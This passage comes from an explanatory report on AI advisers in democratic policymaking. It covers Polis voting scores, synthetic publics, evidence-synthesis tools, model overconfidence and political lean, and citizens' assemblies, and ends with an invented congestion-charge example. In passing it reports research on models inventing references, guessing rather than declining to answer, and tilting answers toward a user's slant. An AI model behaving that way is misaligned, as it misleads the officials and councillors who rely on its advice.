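One way to find statements with broad support is to multiply together the share of each group that agrees, which is roughly how one of Polis's own measures works. Suppose the 1,001 citizens fall into a group of 700 and a group of 301:

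| Statement | Group of 700 | Group of 301 | All citizens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city should introduce the charge" | 90% agree | 10% agree | 66% agree | 0.09 |
| "Early buses must improve before any charge" | 65% agree | 60% agree | 64% agree | 0.39 |

The charge has slightly more support overall, but the statement about buses scores much higher because both groups accept it. Like the Habermas Machine, this measure gives the smaller group more influence than a simple count would, but here a councillor can see the votes behind the score.

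Every statement in Polis comes from a participant or an organiser, and every vote comes from a person, so there is less for a model to get wrong. But Polis can't combine two half-acceptable ideas into a better one. Participants can't vote on a discount for night-shift workers, for example, unless someone proposes it. The votes also don't record why people agree. One person may support better buses because she wants the charge to work, and another because he hopes to delay it.

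Neither tool prevents self-selection. If the council posts a link to a Polis discussion online, a drivers' association can send its members there, just as it can send them to a consultation. The council could instead invite a random sample of residents to use either tool.

### Synthetic publics

A synthetic public is a set of AI-generated respondents that stand in for a human population. A researcher starts with descriptions of people, such as a 45-year-old night-shift cleaner who rents a flat and drives to work, and makes the mix of descriptions match the census. A language model then answers the questions as each person might, and the researcher adds up the answers.

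Invented residents never refuse to reply, which appears to solve self-selection. But they can answer only from what the model has learned about people like them and whatever the researcher adds. Their answers can also change considerably with the model's instructions, as the experiment with invented American voters showed.

A 2026 study of Chile, France and Brazil found that AI-generated respondents had a narrower range of preferences than the human population. People who fit the same description often disagree, and a model that assigns each of them the most typical answer will hide that disagreement.

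Suppose 600 of the 1,001 citizens drive to work, and 60% of them oppose the charge, as do 30% of the other 401. About 480 citizens then oppose the charge, and a narrow majority supports it. If the model assigns each person the most common answer in their group, it will report 600 against and 401 in favour, reversing the city's overall opinion even though it correctly identified what most people in each group think.

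A researcher could ask the model to estimate how opinion divides within each group, instead of giving one typical answer. This would fix the problem in the example if the estimates were accurate, but the council would have to survey real residents to check them.

A narrow range of simulated answers can mislead a council even if the average is right. Suppose residents would accept a daily charge of £5 on average, but some would accept £15 and others no charge at all. If every simulated resident gives a figure between £4 and £6, the council will see the correct average but won't learn that some residents oppose any charge.

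Work on consultation tools also suggests that AI-written responses are tidier than real ones. Francis and colleagues tested how well 20 language models could find the themes that people had identified in a set of responses. The Department for Transport reports that the models found between 46% and 80% of the themes in human responses, but did much better on AI-written ones. A council that tested its software only on AI-written responses could therefore overestimate how well it would work on real ones.

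The most favourable results come from systems given much more information about each person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The model matched about 69% of the person's answers on a major social survey. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81% of their own answers, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the participants. Models given only demographic descriptions were clearly less accurate.

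This result is impressive, but it doesn't show that a council can avoid consulting people, because the researchers had to interview every participant first. It suggests instead that the city could interview a random sample of residents about transport, use the model to guess how they would react to new versions of the charge, and then ask the residents themselves about the most promising ones. The predictions would be least reliable on subjects the interviews didn't cover.

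Invented respondents also let developers test a tool against known answers. DSIT tested Consult's theme-finding on invented people's replies, whose themes the developers already knew. The city could add 20 invented complaints about early buses to a thousand other replies and check whether its software detects the complaint.

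## How reliably do AI tools report what experts know?

Most of what experts know about road charges is in studies that the city's nine transport experts did not write. An AI adviser can search for those studies and summarise them, or it can answer from what its language model learned in training. A search provides sources that an official can check. Answering from training is faster and covers almost any subject, but usually provides no such sources.

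### From a question to a briefing

Nesta's Policy Atlas searches two databases. Once an official has settled on a question about traffic in the city centre, she can limit the search by date, country and research method. The databases have grown since the prototype and now hold more than 400 million academic works and more than 20 million policy documents, according to Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking*.

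A language model screens the results for relevance. It then uses each remaining document's title and abstract to assign a category, such as systematic review, randomised trial or expert opinion, and gives a reason and a confidence score. The category sets a base score for the strength of the evidence, and fixed rules can lower it, for instance if a causal study had a small sample. The model also extracts the policy, the outcome and the effect size, using the full text where it can. Finally, the software groups similar policies into themes and drafts a summary.

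Policy Atlas uses explicit categories partly because the star ratings in an earlier version were inconsistent. The new scores are easier to challenge, but they describe what is typical of a category. A careless systematic review of road charges therefore starts with the same score as a careful one, and the carelessness is rarely evident from the abstract.

Scoring a whole theme is harder. The software takes the highest qualifying score in the theme and caps it if, for example, there is only one study. If it found two systematic reviews reporting a small effect from road charges and twelve weak case studies reporting a large one, the reviews would give the theme a high score. An official who saw that score beside the words "most studies found a large effect" could conclude that strong evidence supported the large effect.

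Errors also accumulate from one step to the next. In a hypothetical case, if the search finds 90% of the relevant studies, screening keeps 95% of those, and the model correctly extracts the main finding from 90% of what is left, the briefing will correctly represent only about 77% of the relevant studies. The official can check the studies the briefing cites, but not the ones that were left out.

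Some tools leave more of this work to people. *Transforming rapid evidence assessments with artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a UK government prototype that searches for papers, proposes a structure for the review and recommends which papers to examine more closely. It then gives an official a table of links, and she has to read the papers herself.

### What the pilots measured

By September 2026, about 100 people in UK government departments had tried Policy Atlas, and the tool had handled more than 1,000 searches. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots in which 50 officials, most from the Department of Health and Social Care and the rest from the Cabinet Office, tried the tool on live policy questions. They mostly valued it for getting oriented in a subject, finding evidence and comparing what other countries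 had tried.

One research officer at the health department said the tool had saved a great deal of time on an urgent request about other countries' policies, but understanding and weighing the evidence had taken as long as ever. We should expect this from a search tool. But if managers shorten deadlines because searches now take minutes, staff could have too little time to weigh the evidence.

The pilots recorded how people used the tool and what they thought of it, but not whether its answers were right. The developers checked the evidence categories against 90 samples that people had labelled and chose GPT-5.2 because it was the most accurate model they tried, but they did not report its accuracy. Even a score of 90% on 90 samples would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

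A better test would be to check whether the tool reaches the same conclusions as a careful human review. Nesta said it was using Policy Atlas to repeat some of its earlier systematic reviews, including one on parenting programmes, and would compare the results. Its September 2026 account of the project does not include results from that comparison.

Accuracy figures exist for some individual steps. The EPPI Centre's *AI in evidence synthesis* describes a project in which AI screening kept every relevant study and rejected 93% of the irrelevant ones. When the AI classified the records, 90% had no errors, 6% had minor errors and 4% had major ones. These are good results, and the AI replaced more than 50 days of human work. But if a search returned 100 relevant studies and 5,000 irrelevant ones, screening at the same rates would let through 350 irrelevant studies, so most of the remaining studies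 would still be irrelevant.

Researchers who write evidence reviews for the UK Foreign Office rated AI tools better for speed than for quality. In *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026), ten researchers tried three kinds of AI tool on 19 products between October 2024 and April 2025. Of their assessments of speed, 44% were positive and 6% negative. For quality, 22% were positive and 28% negative. They found the tools less useful for judging how good a source was, which is where an official with no research training most needs help. The trial collected opinions and did not score the finished reviews against reviews written without AI.

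The tools in that trial are also old now, and this field changes fast. Avis and colleagues describe two tests by Haman and Školník. In 2023, two thirds of the papers ChatGPT listed did not exist, and Haman and Školník advised against using it. Two years later they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches for sources, and strongly recommended it.

### Who decides what the themes are?

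A briefing has to group its evidence, and different methods produce different groups. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) presents a test in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge used each of four methods to label important passages in 63 United Nations documents on AI policy and group the labels into themes.

| Method | What it produced | Main weakness |
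|---|---|---|
| Five experts read the documents | The deepest analysis, including assumptions that the texts left unstated | Slow |
| An analyst worked with a customised version of GPT-4 | 713 labels, each with a quotation, which people developed into 12 themes | Some spurious output, so people had to check throughout |
| A script sent every document to a GPT model | 473 labels with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, later reduced to nine | People had to write the rules for merging themes |
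| A statistical model looked for words that occur together | 14 rough topics | No quotations to check |

All four methods identified the same core subjects, such as human rights and security. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among the methods, because each makes a different trade-off between speed, cost, depth and control. They recommend that departments normally use the second method in the table, in which people develop the themes, and that a named official sign off on whichever method is used.

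Whoever wrote the merging rules for the scripted method decided which themes existed, even though the method looked fully automatic. Suppose the city's software found separate themes for flat charges, discounted charges and charges that vary by time of day. If a rule merged them all into "road pricing", the councillors would have evidence on whether to introduce a charge but not on which kind to choose.

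The test used the experts' reading as the standard for depth, so it could not show whether the software had found anything that the experts got wrong. The GPT models date from 2024, and a newer one would probably need less checking. Better models won't settle who should write the merging rules, though. A department might get a partial technical answer by hiding some known findings in a set of documents and counting how many each method recovers, which the test did not try.

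### Could a model replace the expert at the hearing?

An AI adviser could answer questions directly as well as find studies. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) asks whether language models could replace human experts as advisers to a democratic assembly of several hundred members. The members would consult the models, debate and then vote. He leaves out teams that combine people and AI to keep the comparison simple.

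He gives four main reasons to expect models to do better:

- Availability: good experts are scarce, particularly in poorer countries, and somebody has to find and book them. A model can answer every member at once, at any hour.
- Clarity: experts often forget what it is like not to know their subject. A model can explain a paper again in plainer words, with examples from daily life.
- Control by the questioner: a member can steer the conversation towards what she needs to decide. Human experts also face pressure from interest groups, colleagues and the public, which can shape what they are willing to say.
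- Breadth: a congestion charge involves engineering, economics, health and law, and few experts will venture outside their own field.

The strongest argument for AI tools seems to be that they are available when experts aren't. A councillor with twenty minutes and a two-page summary of a traffic study could ask an AI tool what the summary left out, even if the engineer who wrote the study is away.

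The questioner's control over the exchange is a more doubtful advantage. *Advising or Convincing?* found that some models' answers follow the slant of the user's request, so two councillors who slant their questions about the charge differently may each get a confident expert opinion supporting their side. At a public hearing, they would at least hear the same answer from the same witness.

Špecián also thinks that private consultation would make members' judgments more independent, and that voting would then cancel out the errors left after the debate. Voting can do this only if the errors are mostly random. Members who consult the same model share a source of error, and even different models often choose the same wrong answer.

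### Wrong answers and hidden values

The best-known risk Špecián lists is that models make things up, including references and legal cases, while sounding just as confident. He expected this to become rarer. Haman and Školník's second test suggests it has for tools that search, but a model answering from memory may still make things up.

The AA-Omniscience test, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer when it can't answer a question correctly. In the firm's autumn 2026 tests, some leading models guessed often and others rarely did.

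To see what this means for a councillor, let a be the share of questions a model answers correctly and g its rate of guessing on the rest. The probability that an answer she receives is wrong is

g(1 − a) / (a + g(1 − a)).

Suppose two models each know the answers to half the questions they are asked. On the rest, one guesses 60% of the time and the other 10%. If every guess is wrong, 37.5% of the first model's answers will be wrong, compared with about 9% of the second's. The first model would still look more helpful, because it would answer 80 of every 100 questions and the second only 55. Real models also differ in how much they know, so the one that guesses less isn't necessarily the better adviser. But a council should test any model it plans to buy on questions the model can't answer.

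Špecián worries more about values than about invented facts. Even an adviser that says nothing false has to decide what to put first and what to leave out. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and when these aims conflict, the developers' values influence which one takes priority. If an assembly relied on such a model, a company could make value judgments that the assembly's members should make. Nobody can fully inspect a model to find out which judgments it contains.

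Debate and voting are his first line of defence, because members have to give reasons for what they propose and others can attack those reasons. He adds several further safeguards:

- Training models specially for the advisory role, under rules that a democratic body has approved.
- Teaching members to write good questions and to examine the answers critically.
- Putting the same question to several different models and looking for disagreement.
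- Having models argue against each other, or attach a dissenting opinion to their advice.

Comparing models' answers should work well for catching invented references, since two models are unlikely to invent the same one. But it will often miss a misconception that both models learned from similar training data. Debate has a similar weakness, because a false claim about traffic will go unchallenged if none of the 40 councillors knows enough to question it. Dissenting opinions look more promising where values are at stake, because a councillor doesn't need to know any engineering to see that one opinion puts shorter journeys first and the other puts poorer drivers first.

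### The experts' view, the public's or neither

The largest comparison of models with a panel of experts comes from economics. For years, a forum at the University of Chicago has asked leading economists whether they agree with statements about policy. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) put 885 of these statements to 15 models and checked how often each model chose the economists' most common answer on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

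Scores ranged from 45% for Grok 4.1 to 65% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one step of the economists' answer 97% of the time, but this is a lenient test, because a model that always answered "uncertain" would be within one step of everything except the two strong answers. The models may also have scored higher because they chose "agree" 60% of the time, and "agree" was also the economists' most common response.

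Models matched the panel less often when the economists disagreed with one another. Some of that drop is inevitable. If 40% of the economists choose the most common answer, an economist picked at random will match it only 40% of the time.

The models' confidence is more worrying. They rated their own certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with the economists' 5.8, and Grok 4.1 gave itself 8.4 despite coming last. At the same time they almost never chose "strongly agree", which the economists did 13% of the time. An official could therefore learn the right direction from a model and get little idea of how firmly the profession holds the view. (Gürdal and Torul left optional reasoning modes off, and turning them on might change the results.)

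Outside economics the evidence is thinner. The older models that Fulay and colleagues tested sided with experts on all five topics where experts largely agree, including vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, but five topics are too few to tell us much about science in general. On contested topics, the models took liberal positions more often than conservative ones.

That lean affected the invented voters unequally. When a model predicted how Republican voters would vote on contested policies, 19% of the votes matched the model's own position. When it judged what would serve those voters in the long term, 62% did. For Democrats, the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. A council that asks an AI adviser what would be best for poorer residents may therefore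 get the model's opinion instead of the residents'.

AI models can be just as unanimous about values as about science. *MillStone* (2025) lists controversial issues on which nearly all the models it tested took the same side. Their answers favoured school vaccine mandates 100% of the time, but they also favoured assisted dying and voting rights for people with criminal convictions 99% of the time each, and opposed the death penalty 82% of the time. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a question has a settled answer.

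Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, varied the features of economic policies to see which ones affected models' ratings, and also found a left-wing lean, which was consistent across models. Gürdal and Torul found that the explanations from 13 of their 15 models were closer to the views of market-oriented economists than to those of economists who favour intervention. These results could both be correct, because a model's explanations can match a free-market economist's view of how prices work while its ratings favour left-wing policies.

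Developers can change a model's political lean. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), further training moved two small models to the left or right on most policy issues, and the shift carried over into the other languages tested. The models started on the left, so training them towards the right had the larger effect.

Models' answers also aren't a neutral average of public opinion. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models' answers with the World Values Survey and found that they matched the views of people in the United States, Canada and Chile more closely than those of people in Egypt or Myanmar. Asking in a country's own language brought the answers closer to its people's views in more than 82% of cases.

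These studies compare models with experts or with the public, and seldom with both on the same questions, so they can't say which source a model generally follows. A council could run that test itself. It would put a set of factual questions to its adviser, to the nine experts and to a random sample of residents, keeping the human answers from the adviser. If the experts' typical answer to a question is e, the residents' is c and the adviser's is a, then

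λ = (a − c) / (e − c)

shows where the adviser stands between them. Suppose the experts expect the charge to cut journey times by 12%, the residents expect 4%, and the adviser says 10%. Then λ is 0.75, three quarters of the way to the experts. A value well below 0 or above 1 would mean that the adviser agreed with neither. One question could give any result by luck, so the council would need dozens, and it should leave out those on which experts and residents nearly agree.

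### What developers tell their models to do

The developers' published rules treat settled facts and contested values differently. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer its own opinion on divisive political issues. This restraint is meant for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it.

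OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, is similar. Its 2025 versions told models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe significant positions fairly, with attention in proportion to their support. They gave particular weight to positions that reliable sources support, which favours experts on factual questions. It is less obvious whose support should count on questions of fairness. If most transport economists like road charges and most residents think them unfair, a model could reasonably give either view more space.

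Models follow such rules unevenly. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave no verdict on policy questions, as Anthropic's rule would suggest. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers tended to lean the same way as the user, which is hard to reconcile with an objective point of view.

Both sets of rules also require a model to identify which kind of question it has received, and many policy questions combine the two kinds. If a councillor asks whether the charge is fair to low earners, the adviser should state plainly that a flat charge would cost a low-paid driver £600 a year, if the evidence for that is good, and then set out the competing views on whether £600 is too much. Treating the whole question as contested would hide a fact she needs. The adviser could also make the opposite mistake and treat the whole question as settled, which would be making her decision for her. The overconfidence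 that Gürdal and Torul measured makes this a real possibility, because a model that fails to detect disagreement among experts may present one side's view as established.

A council can add its own instructions within the limits the developer sets. For example, it could tell the adviser which questions about the charge to treat as settled, and publish the list so that an engineer or a resident could object if they thought a question wasn't settled.

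## How can one adviser use both experts and citizens?

One of four designs that an AI adviser could follow is to divide the questions between experts and citizens. A council could start by publishing a list of settled questions about the congestion charge. Experts would answer those, and citizens would have more say over the rest.

| Design | What experts decide | What citizens decide | Who sets the boundary | How it fails |
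|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by question | Factual questions | Value questions | Whoever sorts the questions | Someone files a value judgment as a fact |
| Split by step | How large each effect will be | Which effects matter, and how much | Whoever designs the steps | A reason that everyone misses at the start never comes back |
| Experts inform, an assembly judges | What evidence the assembly hears | What to recommend | Whoever picks the experts and the agenda | The assembly reasons well from one-sided evidence |
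| One side proposes, the other can veto | The options, or the veto | The veto, or the options | Whoever writes the veto rule | The proposers offer only what suits them |

Giving some questions to experts and others to citizens is the easiest approach to explain to the public. But if a council leaves the question about journey times entirely to the engineers, they also get to choose whose journeys to count.

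Steingrüber and Baum divide the choice of an AI system's values into three steps: identifying the relevant reasons, measuring how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict. Experts and citizens can take different steps or share one. For example, residents could list the effects of the charge that matter to them, and experts could add any they had missed, such as extra traffic on the ring road.

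Letting experts add reasons is fairly harmless, because residents can give an added reason no weight. Steingrüber and Baum also mention letting experts veto reasons, which is riskier. An engineer might veto a resident's dislike of cameras as irrational, and then nobody would weigh it.

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss a policy question and make recommendations. It handles choices that emerge during the process, such as whether to offer a discount, better than the other designs do, because the same people consider the facts and the values together.

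Either citizens or experts can hold a veto. If experts propose and citizens can only accept or refuse, experts who prefer a flat charge can offer only that, and residents may accept it even though most would prefer the discount. In the reverse arrangement, citizens propose and experts reject whatever the evidence rules out. Christiano has defended something similar, in which expert consensus filters out discredited theories before citizens and politicians choose. This is reasonable if the filter removes only claims that are clearly false. If experts could also reject a proposal as "unworkable", they would have much the same power as an epistocratic council.

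### How people who aren't experts can check them

All four designs need people without expertise to judge what experts tell them. In *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, Moore (2020) argues that these people have to identify the genuine experts and also, because policy problems are often badly defined, judge how far a claim bears on the decision in front of them. They can learn to discuss a specialism without being able to practise it. Moore describes three ways to organise this kind of judgement.

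In the representative model, elected politicians question and supervise the experts, and citizens only have to make their problems known. Politicians are usually not experts either, which is why Max Weber wanted parliaments to have strong research staff of their own. A council with an AI adviser would similarly need someone other than the supplier to test the adviser's forecasts.

In the participatory model, a small panel of citizens has to do much more, studying the subject and questioning the experts. Everyone else can then rely on the panel's judgment, much as they might rely on a well-informed friend's.

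In the associative model, campaigns, unions and patient groups build up their own expertise. AIDS activists changed how researchers ran drug trials, partly because they could threaten not to cooperate. Farmers in Cumbria had less success after the Chernobyl disaster, when British agriculture officials failed to recognise the farmers' knowledge of how fallout would affect their sheep. In the city, a drivers' association could commission its own traffic forecast. This model comes closest to addressing the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's complaint that research on AI and democracy treats citizens as separate individuals.

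The models can interfere with each other. Challenges from associations keep experts careful but can also spread doubt about sound findings. Citizens' panels often exclude organised campaigners to keep them from dominating the discussion. The council could let associations submit evidence and cross-examine the nine experts, and leave the judging to residents chosen by lot.

### Do people change their minds when they learn more?

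An assembly is worth holding only if people learn from the experts and reconsider. The best evidence that they do comes from deliberative polls with control groups. In 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing national policy in small groups and questioning experts, while a control group of 844 only answered the questionnaires. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply. Some shifts reached 40 percentage points, while the control group hardly changed.

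Ten months later, the participants' policy views no longer differed clearly from the control group's. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a consultation needs to measure what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a good answer if the council votes soon after the assembly, but less reassuring if the charge will need public support for years.

A larger poll on climate policy in 2021 used an automated moderator. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues describe in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* how 962 people met by video in 104 groups while software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members and stepped in when someone was uncivil. Compared with 661 controls, participants' views changed significantly on 22 of 27 polarised questions. Participants also agreed more with four factual statements about climate change, and the increase was largest among those who had been most opposed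 to climate policies. That increase is more useful to the city than a change in preferences, because it suggests that people updated their factual beliefs.

Neither control group read the briefing materials or took part in the discussions, so we can't tell whether the materials or the discussions changed people's minds. Earlier research on citizens' juries found that attitudes shifted more while people gathered information and reflected than during formal discussion. A council might therefore get much of the benefit from giving people a good briefing and time to think.

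Deliberation also doesn't always move people towards the policies experts prefer. In June 2025, 175 Pennsylvania voters took part in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025). Support for free college tuition fell from 60% to 46% as they discussed its effect on university budgets, while support for protecting single-family zoning rose from 46% to 61%. Many economists would welcome the first change and regret the second. Only 34% supported carbon pricing at the end, which is a reason to doubt that informed residents will come round to road pricing.

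What a small group learns can also reach people who weren't there. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 24 voters study a ballot measure for four or five days and write a one-page guide for everyone else. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled 13 experiments on such guides, with 10,872 voters in Oregon and four other states. White voters who had read the guide were about 10 percentage points more likely to be confidently right about the facts than white voters who hadn't. Among Hispanic voters, the difference was about seven points.

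### From an assembly to a national vote

Ireland has put the advice of citizens' assemblies to the whole electorate. Its constitution contained a clause banning nearly all abortions, and in 2017 a national citizens' assembly considered whether to keep it. Of the 91 members who voted, 79 opposed keeping the clause in full, according to The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*. Glennon (2024) recounts in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* that 64% of the assembly then supported abortion without restriction, and that a referendum to clear the way for reform passed in 2018 with 66% of the vote.

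The two percentages are close, but they come from different questions, so the match is partly luck. The assembly may not have changed the result much. In an opinion poll a month before the assembly voted, only 16% of the public wanted to keep the clause as it was. *The death of conservative Ireland?* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) found in an exit poll that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote yes, though age and church attendance mattered most. But people who already wanted reform may have followed the assembly more closely.

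In 2024, voters heavily rejected two further amendments on subjects that an assembly had considered. For the one on care, the assembly had wanted the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community, but the government proposed only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. The defeat is therefore weak evidence of what voters thought of the assembly's own proposal.

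### Can AI improve the discussion?

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,173 Americans discussed a disputed policy in 391 groups of three. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

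The chatbot groups had better discussions, scoring 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen video group about 59% of the time. The benefit was clearest in groups whose members disagreed.

One reason for caution is that the same language model guided the reflection and scored the discussions. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing its scores with another model's and having people check 108 messages. The scores measure qualities such as respect and how well people justified their views, so they don't show whether groups reached more accurate conclusions. Still, a chatbot that asks questions and offers no opinion seems less likely than an ordinary one to lead a thousand residents to the same mistake.

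AI can't yet replace citizens in a deliberation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to recreate a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Even when the simulated citizens were based on real respondents' survey records, the models reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

### Small panels, chosen experts and ignored advice

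A panel of 24 is too small to measure opinion accurately. Its margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, compared with 10 for an assembly of 100 and three for the city's 1,001 citizens. If night-shift workers make up 5% of residents, a randomly chosen panel of 24 has a 29% chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, and can use the panel to learn people's reasons and a larger survey to count how many share them.

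The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that if deliberation changes the panel members' minds, many people outside the panel will now disagree with them and may not feel represented. A bigger panel wouldn't solve this problem. Fishkin and colleagues answer that the panel's result shows what the whole public would think under good conditions. Even if it does, estimating what residents would think isn't the same as getting their consent. The Oregon panels avoid most of this difficulty because they only inform voters, who still decide.

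Organisers also choose which experts the assembly hears. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that such panels are "not easily manipulated by elite framing". But members can't consider evidence that nobody mentions. Christensen and colleagues illustrate how much the choice of experts can matter with the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when Swedish authorities recommended much softer measures than their counterparts in Denmark, Finland and Norway. For the 2019 American poll, a committee with differing views checked the briefing materials for balance. The city could do the same. It could also let supporters and opponents of the charge each nominate some of the experts, and have its AI adviser list relevant studies that no witness had mentioned.

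Governments can ignore a citizens' assembly's recommendations. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) notes the common complaint that these recommendations have no traceable effect, and suggests using AI to compare them with later decisions and publish the results. This can show that a council dropped a recommendation, but it can't make the council explain why. It would help more if the council promised, before the assembly meets, to answer each recommendation in writing. Councillors should still be free to reject recommendations, because they are accountable to voters and the assembly isn't.

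### The finished advice on the congestion charge

The city's adviser splits the work by step. Residents have listed what matters to them, and the nine experts have written down their forecasts without seeing the adviser's. The 1,001 citizens have then answered two separate sets of questions, one about what they expect to happen and the other about a value weight, w. Each citizen's w is the most they think a charge should be allowed to cost a low-paid driver each year if it cut journey times by one percentage point.

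All the figures below are invented. The advice begins:

> The discounted charge is the best option if you would accept between £18.75 and £112.50 a year in costs to each low-paid driver for every percentage point cut from journey times. If you would accept more, the flat charge is best, and if you would accept less, introducing neither is best. The typical resident would accept £65.

The experts' estimates come next, for people who would still drive into the centre:

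| | Middle estimate of the cut in journey times | Lowest to highest | Experts expecting at least a tenth | Cost to a low-paid driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat charge | 12% | 5% to 17% | 7 of 9 | £600 a year |
| Discounted charge | 8% | 3% to 12% | 3 of 9 | £150 a year |

Then the residents' factual judgments, which the adviser keeps out of the main calculation:

> Residents expect smaller cuts in journey times, typically 4% from the flat charge and 3% from the discounted one. Of the 1,001 residents, 441 expect the flat charge to cut journey times by at least 10%. Twenty report that early buses often fail to arrive, and the bus company's records confirm this. Unless the buses improve, the experts expect each cut to be three percentage points smaller, and the discounted charge would be worth introducing only if you would accept at least £30 per point.

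Residents may be counting people who would switch to the bus, so the gap between 12% and 4% may not be a disagreement about traffic. The adviser should ask them whether they are before anyone treats their answer as a mistake.

The last table shows the value weights by group, and which option each person's weight would favour on the experts' middle estimates:

| | People | Typical weight | No charge | Discounted charge | Flat charge |
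|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-paid drivers | 150 | £15 | 84 | 54 | 12 |
| Other drivers | 450 | £60 | 112 | 230 | 108 |
| People who don't drive to work | 401 | £90 | 52 | 184 | 165 |
| Everyone | 1,001 | £65 | 248 | 468 | 285 |

The adviser scores each option by multiplying w by the cut in percentage points and subtracting the yearly cost to a low-paid driver. Having no charge scores zero. With w at £65, the flat charge scores 65 × 12 − 600 = 180 and the discounted charge scores 65 × 8 − 150 = 370.

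The recommendation changes where two options score the same. The flat charge cuts journey times by four points more than the discounted charge and costs £450 more, so the two score the same at £450/4 = £112.50 per point. The discounted charge and no charge score the same at £150/8 = £18.75 per point.

These limits vary with which expert's forecasts are used, but not enough to change the advice for the typical resident. All nine experts expect the discounted charge to cut journey times by at least 3%, and none expects the flat charge to cut them by over five percentage points more. The discounted charge is therefore best on every expert's forecasts at any weight between £50 and £90. At £65, it is also best on the residents' forecasts.

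If people voted according to their weights and accepted the experts' middle estimates, the discounted charge would beat no charge by 753 votes to 248 and the flat charge by 716 to 285. But most low-paid drivers, whose costs everyone else has been valuing, would prefer no charge. The overall figure of £65 doesn't show this, but the table does, so councillors can see that they have to decide whether those drivers' answers should count for more.

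The formula leaves out air quality, the cameras and the money the charge would raise. It also treats every percentage point as equally valuable. A resident who thinks no time saving could justify recording her movements can't express that in pounds, so the advice should report such objections in words beside the tables.

### One score instead

The adviser could instead combine everything into a single score for each option. Suppose it weights the experts' and residents' forecasts equally, so the expected cuts are 8% for the flat charge and 5.5% for the discounted one. If it also uses the typical resident's £65, the discounted charge scores about 208, no charge scores 0 and the flat charge scores −80.

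The recommendation is the same, but a councillor who disagrees with it has much less information with which to challenge it. Suppose she would accept £150 per point. She should choose the flat charge on the experts' forecasts, by 1,200 to 1,050, but the discounted one on the blended forecasts, by 675 to 600. This is because mixing in the residents' lower estimates has raised the threshold at which the advice changes to £180 per point. If she saw only the three scores, she couldn't tell that her choice depended on how the adviser had mixed the forecasts.

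There is still a good case for the single score. Officials have to decide, and a councillor with twenty minutes to read the advice may never reach the second table. If she gives up on the conditional advice, she may vote the way her party or the local paper suggests, which would waste the experts' and residents' work. Conditional advice also makes it easy for officials to decide first and then pick a weight that supports their decision. A single score commits the adviser to one answer before anyone knows how things will turn out.

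Better layout can address some of this. The conditional recommendation takes four sentences, and the tables can follow for readers who want them. A report that gives a single score could also state the weight used to calculate it and the weight at which the recommendation would change.

The council could test which form works better by inventing a scheme and giving some officials the scores for it and others the conditional advice. After giving them twenty minutes to read, it would ask what the adviser recommended and what would change the recommendation. If the officials with the conditional advice couldn't answer, the council should use the single score and print the value weight next to it.
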